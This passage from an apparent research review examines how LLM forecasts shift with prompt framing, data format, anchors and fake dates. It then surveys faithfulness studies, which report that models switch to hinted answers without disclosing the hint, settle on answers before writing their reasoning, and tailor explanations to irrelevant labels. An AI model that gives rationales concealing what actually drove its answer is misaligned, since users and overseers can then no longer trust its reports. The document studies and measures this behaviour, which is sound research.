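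This evidence was weak, partly because a hundred stories about one Oscar still cover only one event. On inflation and unemployment, ChatGPT refused the direct prompt altogether, so there was no direct forecast to compare with the stories. The answers also depended on details of the plot. The inflation figures were rarely right when a professor gave them in a lecture. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine beforehand made Powell's inflation figures lower and less accurate, although the war helped to push prices up.

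*Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* (Ghenis, 2024) used the same technique to compare models before the results for 2025 were known. The models were told to write a scene set in January 2026 in which an economist reviews the 2025 data, after either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump had won the 2024 election. Each model ran 500 times per measure. GDP per person was $388 higher under Harris than under Trump in GPT-4o's stories, and $802 higher in Grok's. Grok's gap was also larger for the reduction in poverty (3.42 percentage points compared with 1.76) and, by a smaller ratio, for air pollution. Claude and Gemini refused to answer.

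With 500 runs per model, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But Ghenis didn't ask for direct forecasts, so the test can't separate what the models expected of the two candidates from how they write fiction. It's also impossible to check which model was closer, because Harris lost and there are no results from a Harris presidency to compare.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, ran a much larger test comparing narrative prompts with direct questions. Twelve models received Metaculus questions with the same news summaries under both prompts. The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked for a range before the final probability. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolves, in which the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. It described them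 as never wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes had them sigh over a failed prediction.

The table gives the Brier scores of six of the models, using the median of five runs for each question. The main set has 334 questions and the second set 130.

| Model | Direct, main set | Narrative, main set | Minimum movement, main set | Direct, second set | Narrative, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
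| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 9.5 points | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 7.8 points | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 5.9 points | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 3.7 points | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 1.2 points | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.6 points | 0.193 | 0.190 |

Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the story prompt on the main set, which contradicts the early claim. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. Excessive caution explains part of the decline. When telling stories, the two Claude models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

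Lu reports accuracy and calibration but not how far individual forecasts moved. The Brier scores still set a minimum for that movement, because the square root of a Brier score is the root-mean-square distance between the forecasts and the outcomes. For DeepSeek-V3, this distance grew from 42.4 to 51.9 percentage points, so the root-mean-square change in its forecasts must have been at least 9.5 points. The minimum for Qwen3-235B is only 0.6 points, but its forecasts could have moved much further, because movements toward the outcomes and movements away from them offset each other in the score.

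The same instruction affected some models more than others. DeepSeek-V3 lost more than 0.08 on both sets of questions, while Qwen3-235B lost almost nothing on either, so the difference between them probably isn't due to chance. The effect on o3 is less certain because the model lost 0.063 on the main set but only 0.017 on the second.

Schoenegger and colleagues estimated one average effect per prompt across all their models, which would not show whether an instruction helped some models and hurt others. In the variance decomposition, such differences belong to the model × prompt term, and they can change which model looks better. On Lu's main set, o3 beat Qwen3-235B by 0.057 with the direct prompt but lost to it by 0.011 with the story prompt. On the second set, o3 was ahead with both prompts, but its lead fell from 0.055 with the direct prompt to 0.035 with the story prompt.

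## Does the way the facts are presented change the forecast?

A forecast can change even when the instructions and the relevant facts stay the same. A user might show a stock's history as a chart instead of a table, leave an unrelated number near the question, or put a different date at the top. Ideally none of this would affect the forecast, but it might, just as the order of the paragraphs did in the binder scenarios.

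Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, began with the simplest format, a table of numbers. They used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the next week. GPT-4o did the same task using each stock's weekly returns (percentage gains or losses) over the previous 12 weeks. The table contained no company names or dates, so the model couldn't easily recall the outcomes.

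GPT-4o largely repeated last week's ranking. A stock that had finished one place higher last week ranked 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's forecast and 0.30 places higher in the human forecasts. Last week's ranking had no significant relationship with the next week's results.

Chen and colleagues call this over-extrapolation and point out that weekly returns tend to reverse. In these contests, however, the reversal came from returns in the three weeks before last week, and last week's return predicted almost nothing. GPT-4o therefore erred mainly by relying on last week's return, and less by getting its direction wrong.

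In another test, GPT-4o received 12 monthly returns for the US stock market and predicted whether the market would rise, fall or stay flat over the next six months. The researchers also simulated histories in which strong months tended to be followed by strong months, and others in which they tended to be followed by weak ones. The latest month had almost the same effect on the forecast in both (a regression coefficient of 6.6 for the most persistent histories and 5.9 for those that reversed most). Adding a summary of research on over-extrapolation to the prompt reduced the effect in real data by about a third, but a general warning about human biases did not.

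Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in much the same way as GPT-4o, and their market predictions had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with its predictions. A shared bias like this leads models to make similar errors, so it can't explain why their forecasts differ.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to forecast a range for stock returns. They picked 500 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023 and gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns for each. GPT-4o forecast the next month's return, a low value that the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. If the forecasts were well calibrated, 80% of actual returns would fall between the low and high values.

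Only 69.3% of returns fell between GPT-4o's low and high values. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each stock's past returns would have contained 78.0%. Almost all of GPT-4o's shortfall was on the upside, where 19.3% of returns exceeded the high value. Its average high value was 10.3%, well below the historical 90th percentile of 14.1%, while its low values were close to the historical ones. The 500 cases came from only 50 months, and stocks tend to rise and fall together, so these percentages are less precise than the sample size suggests.

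Despite underestimating large gains, GPT-4o was optimistic on average. Its mean forecast was 2.0% a month, compared with 1.38% in the histories it received.

### The same history as prices and as returns

A price history and a return history contain the same information if the starting price is known. Each price is the previous price multiplied by one plus the return:

priceₜ = priceₜ₋₁ × (1 + returnₜ)

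| Month | Return | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $100.00 |
| 1 | +10% | $110.00 |
| 2 | −5% | $104.50 |
| 3 | +20% | $125.40 |
| 4 | −10% | $112.86 |

Anyone with the price column can recover the returns by division. For the third month, 125.40/104.50 − 1 is 20%.

Chen and colleagues drew the last 12 months of each of the 500 histories both as a line chart of prices and as a bar chart of returns. GPT-4o's forecasts for the next month were 1.76 percentage points higher with the return chart, a difference larger than the average monthly return in the histories. The forecasts were below the historical average with price charts and above it with return charts. It made little difference whether the question asked for next month's price or return.

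People showed the opposite pattern in a 2019 experiment by Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, which Chen and colleagues adapted. Participants were less optimistic when they saw return charts, so GPT-4o's response to the charts can't be a simple copy of the human bias.

Part of the gap may arise because there are two reasonable ways to average returns. The four returns in the table average 3.75%, but the price grew by only about 3.1% a month, because a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves the price 1% below where it started. The difference between the two averages is roughly half the variance of the returns. If the monthly standard deviation is 11%, about the spread of actual returns in the sample, the difference is 0.6 percentage points, or a third of the effect. GPT-4o may also have misread some charts.

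The format can also change how much weight a model gives each fact. In the Forcerank contests, GPT-4o ranked a stock almost four places higher for a 10-point higher return last week when it read a table, but only about 0.6 places higher when it read price charts. With the table, last week's return counted about 13 times as much as the return from the week before, but with charts it counted only slightly more. The comparison isn't exact because the charts showed daily prices and so contained more detail than the table.

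The chart comparisons tested only GPT-4o. Whether charts help explain why models disagree depends on how other models respond to them. If two models both raised their forecasts by 1.76 points when shown a return chart, the gap between their forecasts would stay the same.

### Numbers that should not matter

An anchor is an irrelevant number that pulls an estimate towards it. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a classic experiment in which a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

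Psychologists summarise such results with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. In the classic result, anchors of 10 and 65 led to estimates of 25 and 45, so the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used the same pair of anchors with similar questions about groups of UN members, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. It calculated each model's average estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, which removes sampling noise. The median shift across six models was 7.17 percentage points, equivalent to an index of about 0.13. The size of the shift varied widely between models, and the higher anchor occasionally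 lowered Llama 2's estimate. All six models are small and old. The largest, Llama 2, has 7 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including larger ones, with two kinds of anchor. In 60 questions, the researchers first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, as in the classic experiment. For example, they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then how many it has. In 40 others, they put an unrelated sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question such as how much a pelican weighs. They ran each version 100 times for most models. They counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and large enough (an index above 0.4 for the first kind of anchor, or an average change of more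 than 20% for the second).

| Model | Anchored by a higher-or-lower question | Anchored by an unrelated number | Average anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.0% | 0.32 |

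Across both kinds of question, the share ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 61% for the smallest Qwen model. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the two models that reasoned at length before answering, had the lowest shares. They are also among the largest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size. But a 2026 study by Lou and Sun, cited in Jhang's work on anchoring, found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

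The scoring makes these shares hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues removed the minus sign when a model's estimates moved away from the anchors, so these cases count as anchoring too. The measure for unrelated numbers also ignores direction and includes ordinary variation between runs, although the significance test should screen out most cases that are only noise. But the cut-off of 0.4 is strict, since the classic experiment's result of 0.36 would not have passed it.

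The number in a higher-or-lower question may also be less clearly irrelevant than one from a slot machine. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords might have picked that number because it is plausible, so a model that moves its estimate a little towards it may be responding sensibly to a weak hint. GPT-4o responded to the numbers in such questions almost three times as often as to unrelated numbers.

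### Where the effect travels inside a model

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry the effect of an anchor. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible numbers and put a sentence containing a number from a slot machine before each one. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the slot machine's number. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. One model in each pair had only been pretrained, and the other had also been trained to follow instructions.

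Two models given the same briefing could make different forecasts because an irrelevant number in it, called an anchor, affects one much more than the other. A high anchor raised the instruction-trained Qwen's average answer by 20% of the range between the low and high anchors, but raised the instruction-trained Llama's by only 2%. On a question with anchors of 15 and 49 days, this would be about seven days for Qwen and less than one for Llama.

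The effect reversed when the researchers offered fewer options. With nine options, the instruction-trained Qwen moved towards both low and high anchors on average, but with two, it moved away from low anchors by 11% of the range and from high anchors by 42%.

To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's internal scores for the correct option and for the anchor. They treated the model as a network of components that pass signals to one another through connections. For each connection, they estimated how much the signal changed when the slot machine's number appeared, and how much that change affected the gap. They used these estimates to rank all the connections.

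A high rank is only an estimate, so they tested the top-ranked connections directly. They ran the control version, kept the signals in those connections, and replaced all the other signals with ones from the anchored version. If the chosen connections carry the anchor's effect, keeping them free of it should make the model answer as if there were no anchor:

share of the effect removed = [gap(chosen connections kept) − gap(anchored)] / [gap(control) − gap(anchored)]

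Keeping the top 5% of connections removed 92% of a low anchor's effect in the pretrained Qwen, but only 41% in the instruction-trained Llama. Ranking connections worked better than ranking whole components, which suggests that anchoring depends more on the connections between components than on a few biased components.

Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top connections, and the connections that mattered for one also worked well for the other. The important connections differed more between models, lying mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and earlier in the Llama models. Instruction training also changed which connections mattered most. Using the instruction-trained Qwen's ranking of connections on the pretrained Qwen reduced the share removed from 92% to 29%.

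These routes explain how an anchor affects the answer in four small models, but not why Qwen is more sensitive than Llama. The evidence for them also comes from factual questions with fixed options. An anchor may affect forecasts more, since Owusu and Feldman found in related work that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate. None of these studies tested this on questions about future events.

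### Numbers that should matter

A market price is also a number in the prompt that pulls a forecast towards it, but a forecaster should usually let it. In Prophet Arena, the price alone was almost as accurate as the best model. If a model's own estimate and the price have independent errors (a strong assumption, since models and traders often rely on the same news), the best weight for the price depends on how large those errors typically are:

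weight on the price = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (price error)²]

Suppose the model's estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points and the price by 10. The price should then get a weight of 400/500, or 0.8, so a model that would otherwise forecast 40% should move to 64% when given a price of 70%. A number from a slot machine should get zero weight. Whether high sensitivity to numbers in a briefing is good therefore depends on where the numbers come from.

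*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates the two cases by using the same numbers with different sources. Each of its 50 questions has a known answer and is shown with an anchor, a number that is either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributes the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other attributes it to a "reliable reference source". The anchoring index uses logarithms so that equal ratios count equally. If the true value is 90, the anchors are 135 and 60. A model that answers 100 after the high anchor and 80 after the low one has an index of ln(100/80)/ln(135/60), or 0.28.

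Subtracting the index for the random source from the index for the reliable one shows how well a model distinguishes the two. Ideally, the random number would have no effect and the reliable one would have some. But a model that already knows the answer can reasonably ignore both, so a difference of zero isn't necessarily a failure. Both figures from the reliable source are deliberately wrong, so the test measures whether a model takes account of the source, not whether doing so makes it more accurate.

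### Averaging several estimates

One proposed remedy for biased judgments is to ask a model for several estimates at once, with a weight for each, and average them. Jhang tested this for anchoring and four other kinds of bias on recent models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher both drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked directly, and when asked for five estimates it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

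There is a simple reason why averaging might not remove an anchor. Suppose each estimate is the true value plus a shift b from the anchor and a random error e:

average of five estimates = true value + b + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅)/5

Averaging reduces the random part but leaves b unchanged. The five numbers are also not independent, because the model writes them in a single response.

Jhang registered 45 tests before collecting the main data. Eleven confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful. In that test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became less accurate at confirming an outcome that the prompt had already revealed. The correct answer in that task is 100%, so any lower number among the five estimates pulls the average down.

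A later experiment measured the effect of asking the model for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights made the model write different estimates, which increased the error by 2.75 percentage points on probability problems with a known answer and by 2.05 points on questions that presented the same facts in different ways. It also widened the gap between the answers to those different presentations by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed each result by less than 0.07 points.

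Huang and colleagues had mixed results with other remedies. The most successful was telling the model to set a standard for its reasoning before answering. This reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama 3.1 8B but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Changing the date

Dates usually belong in a briefing, but they can also prompt a model to recall what happened next. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) used this effect to check whether models' apparent skill at forecasting past economic data is real. The forecasts covered the US central bank's interest rate, inflation and economic growth.

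In one prompt, the date is 15 May 2005, the interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. The model has to forecast the interest rate a year later and must not use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures provided.

The first test keeps the figures and the 2002 limit but moves the stated date far beyond the model's release. A model that follows the limit uses the same information in both versions, so its forecasts should have the same distribution over repeated runs. If they differ, the likely reason is leakage from the training data, which economists call lookahead bias. The training data may include what the central bank did after the real date, but it can't include anything that happens after the fake one.

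A single answer can't show whether a model made a good inference from the figures or remembered the outcome and attached a suitable explanation. According to its explanation, one response to the 2005 prompt used only information up to May 2002. Based on the 1990s, it predicted quarter-point increases at each of the next eight meetings, which would raise the rate by about two points. The central bank then made those increases, and the rate reached 5% in May 2006.

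The second test moves the knowledge limit forward to the original forecast date. A good forecaster may then have reason to respond to the fake date. Speeches that central bankers gave shortly before May 2005 are relevant to the next decision at that time, but not to one decades later. Eliseev and Seleznev call the resulting difference context bias. A model can legitimately use such background, but it has much less of it when forecasting events after its release. Its accuracy on past data can therefore overstate how well it will forecast the future, even if no outcomes have leaked.

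Eliseev and Seleznev tested three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1), and all three failed both tests. Because the models failed the first test, we can't tell from the second how much of the difference came from legitimate background and how much from remembered outcomes. A model could also fail the first test without remembering anything, if it obeys the limit but expects an economy decades in the future to behave differently. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that passing would not prove that a model is free of these biases.

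The tests could also help explain why models disagree. Suppose two models forecast 4% and 5% for May 2006 from the same figures, but both forecast 4% when the date is fake. The original gap would then probably come from what each model remembered or assumed about 2005, since they seem to respond to the figures in much the same way.

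## Does the written rationale explain the number?

People might expect a rationale to include the facts that influenced the model's answer, give enough detail to determine the number, or persuade a reader. Faithfulness concerns only the first of these, so a faithful rationale can still be compatible with very different numbers.

The bill with the presidential endorsement shows how wide a range of forecasts one rationale can fit. Suppose a rationale starts from the 30% base rate, truthfully lists the endorsement and the polls as reasons to go higher, and lists the committee chair's opposition as a reason to go lower. If each factor could have counted for anything from nothing to its full weight, the log-odds could be anywhere from −0.85 − 1.0 = −1.85 to −0.85 + 1.5 + 0.8 = +1.45. The rationale therefore fits every forecast from 14% to 81%. Adding that the endorsement mattered most only raises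 the bottom of that range to 30%. The justifications for the Best Buy call didn't determine the scores either. Two of them mentioned tariffs, but one came with a score of 0.75 and the other with 0.00.

A rationale can also lead to the number but omit where the number came from. For example, it might set out a calculation that comes to exactly 62%, although the model took 62% from a market price and built the calculation to match.

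*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football predictions, labelled 1,456 rationales by whether they mentioned betting odds, recent form, injuries and other categories. The paper cautions that these labels don't show whether the facts mentioned were correct or influenced the forecast. To find out what influenced a forecast, researchers have to change the input and check whether the forecast and the rationale change.

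### Hints that go unmentioned

Early tests of whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer used exam questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models' answers shifted but their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. A 2025 study tested two reasoning models with hints. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

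In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 mostly newer models whose parameters are public. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. They switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these. Young also searched for keywords about the hint, separately in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user would see.

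| Model | Reasoning openly relied on the hint | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks this suggests that models suppress the hint's influence in what they show the user. A simpler explanation is that multiple-choice questions call for a one-letter answer, which leaves little room for anything else. Still, a forecast's rationale is usually part of the final answer, so a faithful reasoning trace does little to help someone who sees only the rationale.

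The rates also depend heavily on the method and the kind of hint. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% in the 2025 study to 74.8%, and Young attributes the rise partly to more explicit hints. Classifying the same Qwen3.5-27B responses differently gave 98.9% instead of 68.3%. The reasoning openly relied on the hint in 79.4% of cases when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

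Some of the missing mentions may not be signs of unfaithfulness. Young ran each version once, so a model could have switched to the hinted answer by chance, without being influenced by the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this objection to faithfulness tests in general, because both the answer and the explanation can change between identical runs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to examine option C more closely and find good reasons for it. If the answer then depends on those reasons, the written reasoning is incomplete but still gives real reasons for the answer.

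### Probing a forecasting model

The most direct test on forecasting itself is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to forecast better. A typical prompt contains five news articles and a question, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model writes out its reasoning, then a short answer and the probability that the answer is right.

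While a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether the model's answer would be right. Training a probe doesn't change the model.

To compare the probe's probabilities with the stated ones, they sorted each set into ten bands and measured how far the average probability in a band was from the share of correct answers:

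calibration error = sum over bands of (share of forecasts in the band) × |share correct − average probability|

On 3,020 answers, the model's stated probabilities had an error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe's probabilities. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%.

Despite the paper's title, this doesn't show that the model had better information than it stated. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe and the stated probability each gave the right one the higher probability about 76% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, but it had learned its calibration from questions with known outcomes. Correcting the stated probabilities with the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap. In a separate test on mathematics, a correction of this sort gave one model a lower calibration error than the probe did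 (0.125 compared with 0.143).

The evidence for unstated information is stronger in another model, GLM-4.5-Air. The probe favoured the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated probability. The probe still did better when the researchers excluded responses whose reasoning had already given a probability.

### Removing articles and adding a false one

Sarfati and colleagues next removed one article at a time and compared the stated probability and the reasoning with the originals. They averaged three answers per prompt. They counted the reasoning as changed only if its wording differed more from the originals than the originals differed from one another.

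The probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases, and in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning showed no corresponding change. Across all 1,303 removals, the correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only about 0.22.

Chance could account for some of the 107 cases. Suppose single answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two averages of three answers then has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/3), or 4.1 points, so the averages will be more than 5 points apart about 22% of the time even if the prompt doesn't change. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the figure is 54%. The paper's main text doesn't report how often averages differed this much when the prompt stayed the same.

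The measure of similarity in wording is also crude. It combines shared words with matching sequences of characters, so reasoning that lost one decisive sentence could count as unchanged. The probability refers to whatever answer the model gives, so if removing an article changes the answer from one court to another, the two probabilities are about different events.

The second experiment added a false article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81.2% of the questions. On 14.7% it mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence, and on 2.5% it adopted the evidence without mentioning the article in any of its three answers. The article therefore usually misled the model, but because the model usually cited it, a reader who checked the article could have caught the error. The researchers note that the 2.5% can't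 be compared directly with the 23% from the removals because the two rates have different denominators.

Across both experiments, changes in the probe's output had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, so the researchers call the probe a "lie detector". The 0.22 figure for the reasoning isn't directly comparable, because it excludes the false articles. The results also don't show that the model was hiding something, since it may have left out an influence that it had no means of reporting.

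### Answering without the reasoning

If the reasoning produces the forecast, skipping it should change the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer immediately. On the main test set, this immediate answer matched the model's most common answer with reasoning on 67% of questions. Its average confidence on each question was also similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

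Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning changed its leading answer to the right one 4% of the time and left it unchanged 72% of the time. For most questions, then, the model had in effect settled on an answer before it wrote its reasoning. The reasoning could still describe the right facts, since the model may use, in a single pass, the same articles it later discusses at length.

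How far this extends to other forecasters is uncertain. On the questions used, finding an answer in the text often helped more than weighing conflicting factors. The 8-billion-parameter model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't. Some of the researchers work at Eternis, which made the model, and Goodfire's AI agent platform ran the experiments with human feedback. The results show that a model trained to forecast can write reasoning that adds little to its number, but not how often this happens when someone asks ChatGPT or Claude for the probability of an event.

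### Explanations that change with a label

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether language models acting as judges change their explanations to suit an irrelevant cue. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose the better of two summaries and explained why. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model with the same meaning, so neither was better. The researchers kept the texts fixed and changed only the labels. Some labels attributed a summary to a language model or to an older extraction program, either correctly or with the two swapped. Others were meaningless badges that looked credible.

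The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. In Mistral-7B, about 43% of the explanations leaned towards what the label implied, as did 25% to 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and at most about 10% in the other three models. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means maximally different. That figure is hard to believe because, by the paper's formula, it means that the two explanations of one verdict were close to opposite in meaning. With the same basic prompt, padding a summary with redundant text changed the explanations by only 0.14 to 0.18.

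The models also changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they saw the true labels after judging with swapped ones. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when they had to write notes with quotations from the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone. This procedure also produced far more ties, which explains part of the drop. A tie is the right verdict on two equivalent summaries, and a model that has found no difference has less reason to switch.

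Asking for reasoning under set headings such as accuracy and fluency didn't have the same benefit. When the summary was padded, the explanations shifted more under this prompt (0.22 to 0.28) than under the basic one. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between models or prompts mean little.

Rationalization could be more or less common in forecasting than in judging. A forecaster has to fill in what the briefing leaves out and choose a number, which leaves more room for a made-up justification than choosing between two supplied texts. But forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, while no later event shows whether a judge chose correctly. Labels can also be informative in forecasting, for example when they identify the source of a figure, whereas the labels in this experiment carried no information about which paraphrase was better.

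### When written reasoning does real work

Written reasoning may still contribute to the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settled on an answer with how early their written reasoning revealed it. They detected the answer inside the model by using probes and by making the models answer partway through their reasoning. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the unfinished reasoning for signs of an answer.

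On general-knowledge questions, the answer was detectable long before it appeared in the text. On graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved along with the text, which suggests that the models needed the steps they were writing. The researchers measured the mismatch between these rates of improvement, where 0 means that they rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

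A forecast could resemble either kind of question. Recalling how often incumbents win may take one step, while turning quarterly sales and a planned price rise into an annual figure takes several. The Eternis results look more like recall, but the Eternis questions had short factual answers.

An incomplete rationale can also reveal mistakes that a reader couldn't find from the number alone. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster that puts a 40% chance on a candidate winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance on the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The two forecasts are incoherent, but a reader can't tell from the numbers which one to change. The paper proposes using the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate to decide. If the 50% turned out to rest on an outdated poll, for example, a reader would know to change that forecast, even without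 knowing what else had influenced it.

### Recovering the answer from the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps someone else predict what a model will do next. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered yes/no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar profile that differed in at most two features. They did this once with only the first answer and once with the explanation as well. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

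normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than ones that other models wrote for the same answer. They therefore contained some information about the model's decision-making that other models, even stronger ones, couldn't supply.

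Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, so the principle could not explain both choices.

Predicting a yes or no is much easier than predicting whether a model will say 55% or 70%. Tests that ask readers to predict a model's answers from its explanation can also overstate what they learned from the text, because models acting as readers can predict the answers without using the explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people as well as models on a related task, but that task also involved predicting a model's answers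 to altered questions.

There seems to be no published test of whether a person or another model can recover a forecast from its rationale alone. In Prophet Arena, a grader judged how well the reasoning matched the probability, but the grader had been given that probability, so the grades don't settle the question. A proper test would remove the forecast and any other figure that gives it away, then ask readers to estimate the forecast from the remaining text. Readers who saw only the question would provide a baseline. If they typically missed the model's number by 20 points and readers with the rationale missed by 18, the rationale would have done very little to narrow down the number.

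### What rationales do to readers

An explanation can make readers accept more of an AI's answers, whether or not the answers are right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and knew they would earn a bonus for each correct judgment. They accepted more answers, including wrong ones, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Their acceptance rate was closest to 50%, the share of answers that were right, when the explanation covered both sides. The study had only 25 people per condition, so its estimates of these effects are imprecise.

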